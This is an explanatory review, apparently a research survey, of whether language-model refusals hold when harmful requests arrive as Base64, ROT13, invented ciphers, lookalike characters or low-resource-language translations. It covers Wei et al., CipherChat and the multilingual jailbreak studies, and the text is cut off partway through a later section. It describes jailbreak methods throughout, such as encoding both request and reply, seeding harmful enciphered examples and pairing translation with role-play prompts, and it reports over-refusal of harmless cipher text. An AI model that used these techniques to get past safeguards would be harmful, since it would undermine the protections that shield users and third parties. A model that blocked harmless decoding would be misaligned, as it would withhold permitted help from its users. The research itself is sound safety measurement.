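# Do safety behaviors generalize across encodings, ciphers and translations of harmful input?

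## What does it mean to put the same request in another form?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests and to ignore instructions that a stranger has planted in an email or web page the model is reading. But a person can put almost any text in another form without changing its meaning, by translating it, putting it through a cipher, or converting it to Base64, a format that lets computers pass files through systems built for plain text. Current models can read many of these forms, but that doesn't guarantee that their safety behaviors hold when a harmful request arrives in one of them.

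### How a model learns to read and to refuse

Training has two stages of very different sizes. During pretraining, the much larger stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the datasets for large systems at several terabytes, with about four bytes of English text per token, the unit in which a model reads. One terabyte therefore holds about 250 billion tokens. Developers filter this text, but they do not individually choose the skills the model learns from it. The web contains Base64 strings, ciphers from puzzle pages and Russian typed in Latin letters, and a large model learns to handle all of them to some degree.

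In safety training, which comes after pretraining, developers adjust the model using examples and judgments by people and other AI models about which responses are better, until it answers harmless requests and declines harmful ones. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that the pretraining data is larger and more diverse than the safety data. They therefore hypothesize mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to forms of input that its safety training does not reach.

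Safety training aims to produce refusal, which means the model declines to carry out a request it has been trained to treat as harmful. A jailbreak is a user input that gets around refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, distinguish refusing a harmful instruction from withholding harmful output. The distinction matters for ciphers because "decode this message" is a harmless instruction even when the message is harmful.

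A classifier is a separate model, or a probe on the main model's internal activations, that judges whether input or output is harmful. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* describes classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and warns users that Base64, hexadecimal and other cipher-like text can trigger them by mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent chatbots a harmless message in ROT13, a simple letter cipher, asking them to reply with the name Christopher if they understood it. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google did so, but a safety filter of this kind paused the chat with Claude Opus 4.6. This was over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of a harmless request. Because it came from the filter, the test gives no evidence about what the model would have done.

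Resistance to prompt injection concerns whose instructions a model should follow. A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material a model processes, such as an email or web page, that the model follows against the wishes of its user or developer. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarizes how several vendors rank what a model reads: the developer's prompt has high authority, the user's message has medium authority, and web pages and tool outputs have none. An injection need not ask for anything harmful in itself. It might make a customer-support bot recommend a competitor, which breaks only the application's own rules, and a classifier looking for weapons chemistry would let it through.

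### The kinds of transformation

A transformation is any change to the form of a text that leaves its meaning recoverable. Some transformations need a key to reverse, and some can't be reversed to give exactly the original text. Both differences matter to anyone who wants to check a text before the model acts on it.

| Transformation | What changes | Key needed? | Exact original recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
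| Encoding (Base64, hexadecimal) | A public rule rewrites the text | No | Yes |
| Cipher (Caesar, Vigenère, a private letter table) | A rule with a key or mapping replaces or reorders letters | Yes, though a reader can guess a simple one | Yes, with the key |
| Lookalike letters | A Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin one it resembles | No, but a list of lookalikes | Usually, unless the text mixed alphabets from the start |
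| Invisible characters | Zero-width characters sit between the letters | No | Yes, by deletion, unless the original had some |
| Full-width characters | Wide letterforms from East Asian typesetting replace ordinary ones | No | Yes, unless the original mixed both widths |
| Translation | The language | No, but knowledge of the language | No, only the meaning |
| Transliteration | The script, following the sound | No, but knowledge of the spelling habits | Often not |
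| Code-switching | Two or more languages mix in one text | No, but knowledge of each language | No, only the meaning |

The line between encodings and ciphers is less firm than the table suggests. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, and that number is the key, but there are only 25 shifts to try. The DeepSeek model in Sweigart's test worked out the key without being given it. ROT13 is a Caesar cipher with the shift fixed at 13, so its key is effectively public. Researchers also classify these methods differently. Maskey and colleagues count both Morse code and Bacon's cipher, which spells each letter using only two symbols, as encodings. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups Base64 with transliteration and low-resource languages (those with little text in a model's training data, such as Yoruba or Zulu), and puts misspellings and swapped characters that a person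 can still read in a separate class.

Strong encryption matters little here, because a harmful request poses no danger if the model cannot read it. AES, a modern encryption standard, is unreadable without its key, and the five 2024 models that Maskey and colleagues tested scored 0.07 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, at recovering AES text.

The Unicode variants are easiest to miss because a person may see nothing wrong. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) gives the example of Latin "o", which is U+006F, and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, which is U+043E. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) reports that online platforms block most invisible characters other than the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, so these two are the most likely to get through. Both characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling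 needs the non-joiner, so a filter that deletes it everywhere will damage ordinary Persian.

Unlike character-level changes, translation usually can't be reversed exactly. An English sentence translated into Zulu and back will rarely have the same words, so a checker that compares wording can't rely on an exact match. Transliteration has a milder version of this problem, since Чайковский can be written in Latin letters as Tchaikovsky, Chaikovskii or Čajkovskij.

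### One word in three forms

A computer stores the word "Hello" as five bytes, one per letter, and Base64 converts them up to three at a time. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, describes how to split the 24 bits in three bytes into four groups of six and use each group to pick one character from an alphabet of 64. "Hel" becomes SGVs. The remaining two bytes, "lo", become the three characters bG8, and an equals sign fills the fourth place. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the current version of the standard, normally requires this padding. The result is SGVsbG8=, which anyone can decode.

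ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Hello" becomes Uryyb. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, a second pass restores the original. Like "Hello", Uryyb has five letters, an initial capital and a double letter in the middle. Base64 preserves none of these features. It encodes "Hello" as SGVsbG8=, but adding a space before the word changes the encoding to IEhlbGxv. The two encodings match in two of their eight positions.

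The model does not receive any of these as letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and swaps each for a number. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (no relative of Base64, despite the name), a procedure that repeatedly merges the pairs of bytes that occur together most often in a body of training text. It ends with a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Frequent words get a token to themselves, and "Hello" is a single token in the example that Together AI's *Tokens and tokenization* gives. Rare strings have to make do with fragments, roughly like this:

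| Form | Characters | Illustrative split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | Hello | 1 |
| Base64 | 8 | SG · Vs · bG · 8 · = | 5 |
| ROT13 | 5 | U · ry · yb | 3 |

The token splits in the Base64 and ROT13 rows are invented for illustration, and real splits depend on the tokenizer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens.

Longer texts consistently take many more tokens when they are encoded. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) ran a 613-character passage through the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The passage took 128 tokens in English, or about 4.8 characters per token, and 294 after a Caesar shift of three, or about 2.1. In a collection of some 120,000 prompts, a simple cut-off on that ratio separated plain English from five kinds of transformed text with at least 99% accuracy. However,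 the ratio doesn't measure whether a text is harmful, and by itself it cannot be used to distinguish scrambled English from Chinese or Arabic, which also have few characters per token. Bacon's cipher is the most extreme case, with 7.93 times as many tokens as the original. Maskey and colleagues think this is partly why models fail to read it.

The token penalty is smaller for languages other than English, and it is shrinking. A French request for a train ticket takes 19 tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer and 15 in GPT-5's, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*; the older tokenizer splits "voudrais" into "v", "oud" and "rais". Lookalike letters also fragment words. OpenAI's GPT tokenizers work on bytes, so they can represent any Unicode string, as *GPTF-8* explains. But the Cyrillic "о" takes two bytes and the Latin "o" takes one, so a "Hellо" containing the Cyrillic letter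 no longer matches the token for "Hello". The two words look the same to a reader, but the model receives different numbers. If the model treats them alike, it learned to do so in training, and its tendency to refuse has to generalize across them in the same way.

### What has to go wrong, and how studies count it

For a safety failure to matter, the model must understand the transformed request, not refuse it, and give a usable answer. Studies of attacks tend to focus on refusal, but models also often misunderstand the request or give an unusable answer.

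Models can't always decode a request written in cipher. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in August 2026 on harmless one-word ciphers, with the rule stated in the prompt and no tools to run it. Average accuracy was between 50 and 60%, which probably understates what the models can do, since a correct answer with any extra text around it counted as wrong. Skill also varies widely by model and by cipher. In tests by Maskey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 on the Caesar cipher and 0.12 on Vigenère, whose shift changes from letter to letter, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.19 on Caesar. Those are 2024 models, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro read Sweigart's ROT13 message without trouble.

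The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a study counts as answered and not refused. What counts as answered differs between studies. Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests in plain English, in Base64 and in an obscure cipher. All the numbers here are invented:

| Outcome | Plain English | Base64 | Obscure cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 95 | 60 | 5 |
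| Did not understand | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Understood, but gave nothing usable | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Gave a usable answer | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| **Attack success rate, counting everything not refused** | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| **Attack success rate, counting only usable answers** | 3% | 20% | 2% |

By the looser count, the obscure cipher defeats the model's safety behavior almost completely, but by the stricter count it is safer than plain English. Neither count isolates how often the model refuses requests it understands. Of the ten cipher requests the model understood, it refused five and gave usable answers to two. That is an attack success rate of 20%, about the same as for Base64 (20 out of 90). If the next version of the model reads the cipher fluently and nothing else changes, the stricter figure will rise from 2% to about 20%.

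An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) put 50 harmful requests to three small open models in Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and judged the same attack in several ways. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a rate of 96.0%. The rate was 2.7% when another language model judged the replies, scoring refusals as zero and other replies on how specific and convincing they were. The researchers also read the 50 final replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The 2.7% figure may also be inaccurate, because nobody had checked that judge's verdicts against human labels. Two of the three models date from 2023, so the result is useful for comparing scoring methods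 but is weak evidence about models now in use.

Wei and colleagues avoided part of the problem by labeling replies "unclear" when they missed the point or showed no understanding. They did not score the quality of on-topic answers, so a wrong or useless answer still counted against the model.

The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, *p* is 1%, and 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60% with no change in the attack. Their low-resource language test kept the best of four languages for each request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing results from unequal numbers of attempts to a drug trial that compares three-year survival in one group with two-year survival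 in the other. They argue that many published rankings of attacks and models rest on comparisons that are no more valid.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight open-weight models the same requests in plain form and then in jailbreak form, and the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreak versions than to the plain ones. These models may be robust, but Maple and colleagues list failure to interpret the altered prompts among the possible explanations, and a model that is safe for that reason could become less safe as it gets better at interpreting them.

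## Do models refuse harmful requests written in codes and ciphers?

In 2023 the leading models refused far fewer harmful requests written in a code they could read than in plain English. Later evidence is more mixed, and much of it comes from models that developers have since replaced. An attack success rate combines whether a model can read a cipher with whether it refuses what it reads, and the early experiments are still useful because they make it possible to roughly separate the two.

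### Base64 and ROT13 in 2023

To test mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues chose 32 requests that the models' developers had treated as harmful. They took half from the examples in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the other half from Anthropic's adversarial testing. They sent these requests to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo in about 30 ways. They labeled the replies by hand because many were encoded and contained mistakes. The table gives percentages of the 32 requests for the two larger models. Leetspeak, in the last row, replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols.

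| Form of the request | GPT-4: answered | Refused | Unclear | Claude v1.3: answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3 | 94 | 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Base64, with the answer also in Base64 | 34 | 66 | 0 | 38 | 56 | 6 |
| Base64, with an ordinary answer | 9 | 88 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| Plain English, with the answer in Base64 | 6 | 94 | 0 | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| ROT13 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 3 | 6 | 91 |
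| Leetspeak | 9 | 84 | 6 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Encoding both the request and the answer in Base64 raised the share of on-topic answers from 3% to 34% for GPT-4 and from 0% to 38% for Claude v1.3. GPT-4's 34% is only 11 answers out of 32, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 52%, but the difference from plain English is too large to be chance.

More surprisingly, when only the request was in Base64 (third row), GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and Claude v1.3 97%. So even in 2023, refusal mostly carried over to encoded requests, but it failed much more often when the answer was also to be encoded. Wei and colleagues infer that the beginning of a model's reply helps determine whether it goes on to refuse, and that encoding the reply weakens this effect. They also conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer. The table gives little support for that, because with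 only one side encoded, GPT-4 answered three requests in one case and two in the other, and Claude v1.3 answered none and one.

GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of the requests written in ROT13, and Claude to 91%, so a strict count of harmful answers makes ROT13 look safer than Base64. But five of GPT-4's 12 clear replies answered the harmful request. That is 42%, close to the figure for Base64, although 12 replies are too few for a firm comparison. GPT-4 seems to have been safer in ROT13 mainly because it could hardly read it. Wei and colleagues suggested at the time that GPT-5 might handle ROT13, and in Sweigart's 2026 test, chatbots from three companies did read a message written in it.

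GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow Base64. When both the request and the reply were meant to be in Base64, it answered 3% of requests, the same as in plain English, and 91% of its replies were unclear. It also failed on a harmless control request in Base64. Its low answer rate therefore reflected a lack of skill with Base64 rather than especially strong safety training, since some role-play jailbreaks worked on it 97% of the time. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models can acquire new weaknesses along with new abilities. They argued for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms must be able to process whatever the model they protect can process.

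When only the request was in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of the time, although it couldn't read the text. A refusal in the table therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the request. Some models may refuse input just because it looks strange, which would block harmless encoded requests as well as harmful ones.

### Harmful examples or the cipher itself?

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat, a test framework that uses the prompt to help models that have trouble with a cipher. Each conversation opened with instructions that gave the model a role, explained the cipher and included three enciphered examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. A program then enciphered the test request and deciphered the reply. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 requests in each of 11 categories, in both Chinese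 and English. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were unsafe, and human checks in the crime category put its accuracy at 96.3%.

Yuan and colleagues call all the transformations they tried ciphers, though several are encodings. ASCII, for example, is a standard that assigns a number to each English letter. In the crime category, GPT-4 gave no unsafe replies to requests in plain English, but it gave them 55.3% of the time in Morse code, 68.3% in ASCII and 73.4% in a Caesar cipher. Averaged over all 11 categories, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 72.1% of the time in ASCII, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 23.7% of the time.

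Some transformations failed because the models could not use them. Human annotators read 50 replies for each one and counted those that were natural and relevant to the request:

| Transformation | Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid replies | GPT-4: valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | English | 48% | 100% |
| Caesar | English | 0% | 94% |
| Morse code | English | 0% | 86% |
| Atbash (the alphabet reversed) | English | 0% | 24% |
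| UTF | Chinese | 52% | 98% |
| Unicode | Chinese | 72% | 98% |
| ASCII | Chinese | 6% | 6% |
| GBK (a Chinese character set) | Chinese | 0% | 0% |

The researchers also made up a cipher by assigning letters at random. Neither model could use it, even with more than ten examples. The researchers concluded that models rely on having seen a letter cipher during pretraining, which would explain why Caesar worked and an equally simple invented alphabet did not. Models released since then can learn new alphabets during a conversation.

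CipherChat changes several things at once, and its headline rates don't isolate the effect of the cipher. The researchers therefore repeated the English tests on GPT-4 with parts of the opening instructions removed or replaced:

| Examples in the prompt | ASCII: unsafe replies | Caesar: unsafe replies | Morse: unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 68.3% | 73.4% | 55.3% |
| None | 6.5% | Hardly any valid replies | Hardly any valid replies |
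| Harmless | 2.0% | 25.6% | 39.7% |

The harmful examples accounted for most of GPT-4's unsafe replies in ASCII. But the same kind of examples had almost no effect in plain English, where its rate of unsafe replies was 1.0%, so getting past its refusals took both the encoding and the examples. The Caesar and Morse results are stronger evidence of mismatched generalization. In those ciphers, GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to between a quarter and two fifths of the requests when the examples were harmless. Such examples could teach it the cipher but didn't show it any unsafe replies to imitate.

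In one version of the CipherChat test, the prompt described the conversation as enciphered, but every message was in ordinary language. GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies in English was 70.9%, about as high as for the real ciphers. This suggests that a good part of what CipherChat measured came from the framing and the examples, and that enciphering the messages was only one way of setting them up.

### Are better readers less safe?

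The title of the CipherChat study implies that GPT-4's greater skill made it less safe, and the averages over all categories support this. But GPT-4 could differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo in reading more of the requests, in refusing fewer of those it read, or in both. Dividing the rate of unsafe replies by the rate of valid ones gives a rough estimate of how often each model complied when it understood. Three transformations in the crime category were readable enough to both models for this comparison:

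| Transformation | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe replies | As a share of valid replies | GPT-4: unsafe replies | As a share of valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII, English | 37.2% | 78% | 68.3% | 68% |
| UTF, Chinese | 39.2% | 75% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Unicode, Chinese | 26.6% | 37% | 10.7% | 11% |

On this estimate, GPT-4 complied with a smaller share of the requests it understood in all three cases. It still complied with more requests overall in ASCII and UTF because it understood about twice as many. In Unicode, the drop in compliance more than offset the gain in understanding, so GPT-4 was safer overall. The validity figures come from only 50 replies each, so the ASCII difference could easily be noise, but the two Chinese results are harder to explain that way. It would be more accurate to say that GPT-4's refusals improved more slowly than its ability to read the encoded requests.

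Anthropic's Claude 2 is an early example of a model that could read a code and still refused harmful requests written in it. When Yuan and colleagues ran the English crime requests on several other models, Claude 2 gave valid replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none were unsafe. None of the other models could use ASCII reliably. Claude 2 could not use the Caesar cipher, so its result covers only one encoding, and the requests covered only one category of harm.

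Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, tested ciphers that a model learns during the conversation. Within a family of models, the more capable ones again tended to be more vulnerable, while weaker ones could not learn the harder ciphers at all. This comparison used 35 harmful requests. Contrary to this trend, GPT-4o mini was slightly more vulnerable than the more capable GPT-4o on a larger test. All the Claude and GPT models tested date from 2024.

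These results fit the idea that a model is more vulnerable the better it reads a cipher relative to how well it refuses harmful requests written in it. A more capable model reads ciphers better, so it can end up less safe unless its refusals also improve enough. Claude 2 and GPT-4's results in Unicode suggest that this much improvement is possible.

### What happens when the only task is to decipher?

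Maskey and colleagues asked models only to decipher text, whereas the experiments above asked them to answer enciphered requests. They put 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful requests and 100 harmful responses through each of nine ciphers, then asked five models from 2024 to decipher the resulting 2,502 samples. The prompt included one worked example for each cipher. If a model can decipher harmless texts but often fails on harmful ones, refusal is a likely reason.

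The table shows the share of texts that two of the models recovered exactly, for the three ciphers that at least one of them read well.

| Model and cipher | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Caesar | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Morse | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Atbash | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
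| GPT-4o, Morse | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Maskey and colleagues report averages over these three ciphers and Bacon's cipher, which neither model could read. On harmful requests, average accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.46 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.48 to 0.42 for GPT-4o. The difference between the models is clearer in the individual ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about a third of its accuracy on harmful requests in all three. GPT-4o lost no accuracy in Morse code, and in Caesar it deciphered harmful responses slightly more reliably than harmless texts. GPT-4o seems to have treated most of this material as text to translate.

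The harmful texts may differ from the harmless ones in length or vocabulary, so the gaps could partly reflect how hard the texts are to decipher. GPT-4o's results in Morse are some evidence against this, because if the harmful texts were much harder, its scores should have dropped too.

A model can also fail to recover the exact text without refusing. The researchers used a second measure, BLEU, which gives partial credit for overlapping sequences of words. On harmful requests in the Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.65 on BLEU and 0.64 on exact match, as one would expect if it deciphered about two thirds perfectly and refused the rest. In Atbash it scored 0.89 on BLEU but only 0.58 on exact match, so in most of its failures it must have got just a few words wrong. Maskey and colleagues noticed replies with "boom" in place of "bomb". It isn't clear whether these are decoding errors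 or a mild form of suppression.

Whether a model should refuse this task at all is debatable. The researchers count a refusal to decipher a harmful request as over-refusal, because the deciphered text is only a question. They would prefer a model that deciphers the request and then responds carefully. That seems right for a moderator or a teacher who comes across a coded message. The researchers do think a model should withhold harmful responses it deciphers. But the responses in their dataset are mostly short openings such as "Sure, here is how", and a user who enciphers such a text must already have it. The third column therefore measures a model's willingness to print alarming words more than its willingness to reveal anything dangerous.

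They also added safeguards to GPT-4o, with very uneven results. A filter that rejects statistically improbable text cut GPT-4o's rate of exactly deciphering harmless Caesar texts from 0.90 to 0.10, but barely affected Morse code. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, only lowered GPT-4o's average score on harmful requests from 0.42 to 0.41 when it checked the input alone. When it checked the output, the average fell to 0.05, with no loss on harmless texts, probably because GPT-4o had by then turned the cipher into English, which the classifier could read. The classifier would not have that advantage if the model replied in cipher.

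### Invented codes and newer models

Developers can add well-known codes such as Base64, Morse and Caesar to safety training, but they can't add every possible code. There are 26 factorial (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways to rearrange the English alphabet alone, and other schemes act on whole words.

One group of researchers tested how well safety training generalizes by making up language games, which are rules for distorting words, like Pig Latin. The attack success rate was 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% for GPT-4o mini and 93% for GPT-4o. The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to handle harmful requests safely in their games, but it still failed to identify harmful content in other games. It had apparently learned to be careful with particular rules rather than to look for the meaning of the text whatever rule was used.

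This result is more informative than the success rates because it shows that refusal can fail to generalize even between closely related transformations. But it comes from one 2024 model with limited extra training, and a developer that includes many kinds of transformation in training from the start might do better.

Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that several more recent models can learn a new cipher from the conversation, and that their refusals weaken to varying degrees when requests are written in it. Models that were allowed to reason first translated the request into plain English and still refused. The experiments were therefore run with reasoning turned off, so there is no comparable success rate for models that reason. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.5, all of which now have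 successors.

If the observation about reasoning holds up, we can infer less about current systems from the older figures. GPT-4 in 2023 had to read the cipher, judge the request and compose a reply without a separate stage for writing out the plain text. A model that reasons first has the request in English before it decides what to do, and its safety training is strongest in English. A simple comparison of the same models on the same ciphers, with reasoning on and off, would settle this.

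### Are the unrefused answers usable?

A model that answers a harmful request may still answer it incorrectly. Wei and colleagues thought the answers they obtained often looked informative and accurate, but did not score them. Scoring is difficult because only an expert can judge whether dangerous instructions would work, and because there is usually no version of the model without safety training to compare with.

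Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, either through an instruction or through extra training, then applied eight jailbreak methods and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded math problems to involve bombs or drugs, so that the model's existing safety training would lead it to refuse. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

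tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on replies in which the model did not refuse. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems, but one method had a tax of 91%, which cut its accuracy to about 8%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, so getting past refusal does not inevitably cause a loss. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26%.

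Jailbreak methods with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so an attack success rate gives little indication of how good the answers are. The loss was also no smaller for larger models, from Llama 3.1 8B up to 405B. Nikolić and colleagues did not test ciphers. Their closest method was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which made Llama 3.1 70B lose more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems.

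Anthropic has measured the loss in performance for techniques closer to ciphers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, using two attacks that break a request into pieces and disguise the reply. The model reasoned before answering. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

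By the formula above, those are taxes of 56% and 34%. But each question on GPQA Diamond has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%, and the formula counts those points as retained ability. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 49.2 points above that level. Under the first attack, its margin fell to 7.3 points, about 15% of normal, so its answers were only a little better than guesses. Under the second, it kept 24 points, or about half. Because some attacks reduce accuracy much less than others, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find new ones that reduce it even less.

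Models also lose capability when they use ciphers taught in conversation. Huang and colleagues gave models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, in ciphers of increasing difficulty, and every model's score fell as the cipher got harder. The more capable model in a family kept a higher score at the cipher difficulty where the attack worked best on it. In the Llama 3.1 results, by contrast, larger models did not show a smaller loss. The difference may arise because part of the loss under a cipher comes from the effort and errors of decoding, which better models can reduce, whereas many of the methods that Nikolić and colleagues tested change a question's wording or context and need no decoding.

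The loss of ability protects against some requests more than others. An insult or a scam email still works with a few errors, but a chemical procedure with one wrong step may fail. Nikolić and colleagues note that AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, found little loss of ability under the one jailbreak it tested, while StrongREJECT, another benchmark, found that jailbreaks lowered scores on MMLU. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU measure knowledge and reasoning one question at a time, so they may understate the damage to long technical answers, where errors can accumulate.

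## Do models refuse harmful requests translated into other languages?

The commercial models in the most recent large test refuse most harmful requests in all ten languages tried, and some are less safe in English than in Swahili or Bengali. In 2023, models were much safer in English than in languages like these, and small open models are still safer in English. This also affects people who aren't trying to get around a model's safeguards, because a Zulu speaker who asks a dangerous question in Zulu gets only the protection the model has in that language.

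### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used English test set, and used Google Translate to translate them into 12 languages. They sent each version to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labeled them by hand. The table gives percentages for some of the languages. The last column excludes unclear replies.

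| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Italian | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Bengali | 13 | 81 | 6 | 14 |
| Zulu | 53 | 17 | 30 | 76 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43 | 45 | 12 | 49 |
| Hmong | 29 | 5 | 67 | 86 |
| Guarani | 16 | 18 | 66 | 47 |

GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong than in Zulu (first column), but it refused only 5% of the Hmong requests. Two thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. With Hmong and Guarani, it often just named the language or translated the request into English. It also misread some requests in low-resource languages, in one case taking the "script" in a request about hacking to mean a theater script. As with ROT13, poor understanding reduced the number of harmful answers.

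The 79% for which the study is known counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four rows). The average for a single language was 35%. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.531)(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.289)(1 − 0.160) ≈ 84%

The actual figure of 79% is a little lower, presumably because the same requests tended to succeed in several languages. Extra attempts alone can't explain the difference from English, since four independent tries at the English rate would reach only about 4%. The fairest comparisons are with the other groups of four languages that Yong and colleagues combined in the same way, which reached 11% for high-resource languages and 22% for medium-resource ones.

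The same version of GPT-4 answered only 0.2% of the requests in a Base64 attack taken from Wei and colleagues. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against this attack. If so, protecting against one well-known encoding did not protect against requests translated into Zulu.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, separated accidental from deliberate misuse. In the accidental case, a person simply asks in their own language. In the deliberate case, an attacker combines a translated request with a jailbreak. For their test set, MultiJail, native speakers translated 315 English prompts into nine languages. Deng and colleagues sorted these by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining: more than 1% made a language high-resource and less than 0.1% made it low-resource.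 This table gives the percentage of unsafe replies when they sent the prompts with nothing added:

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 10% of requests in low-resource languages, far below the 35% average across Yong and colleagues' four low-resource languages. The choice of languages probably explains most of this gap. Both groups tested Bengali on the same version of GPT-4 and got almost the same rate, 12.7% and 13.3%, although they used different prompts and only one of them used human translators. Deng and colleagues counted Bengali as low-resource, along with Swahili and Javanese. Yong and colleagues put it in their middle group and reserved "low-resource" for languages with much less text online.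 A rate for "low-resource languages" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which languages were tested.

Deng and colleagues tested deliberate attacks by putting a popular English role-play jailbreak before each prompt. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 28% in English and to an average of 41% in the other languages. The rate was 79.05% when a prompt counted as successful if it worked in any of the languages. That nearly matches Yong and colleagues' figure, but only by coincidence, since their test used no jailbreak text. When Deng and colleagues translated the jailbreak as well, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average unsafe rate fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They think the model no longer fully understood the jailbreak.

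### Small open models

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested whether the kind of transformation matters as well as the language. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench with a harmless prompt of the same sentence structure and length. They put every pair into 18 languages in four ways: plain translation, transliteration, code-switching, and a round trip through machine translation before the final version. The languages form four tiers, from English and Spanish at the top to Yoruba, Zulu and Guarani at the bottom. The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, all open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

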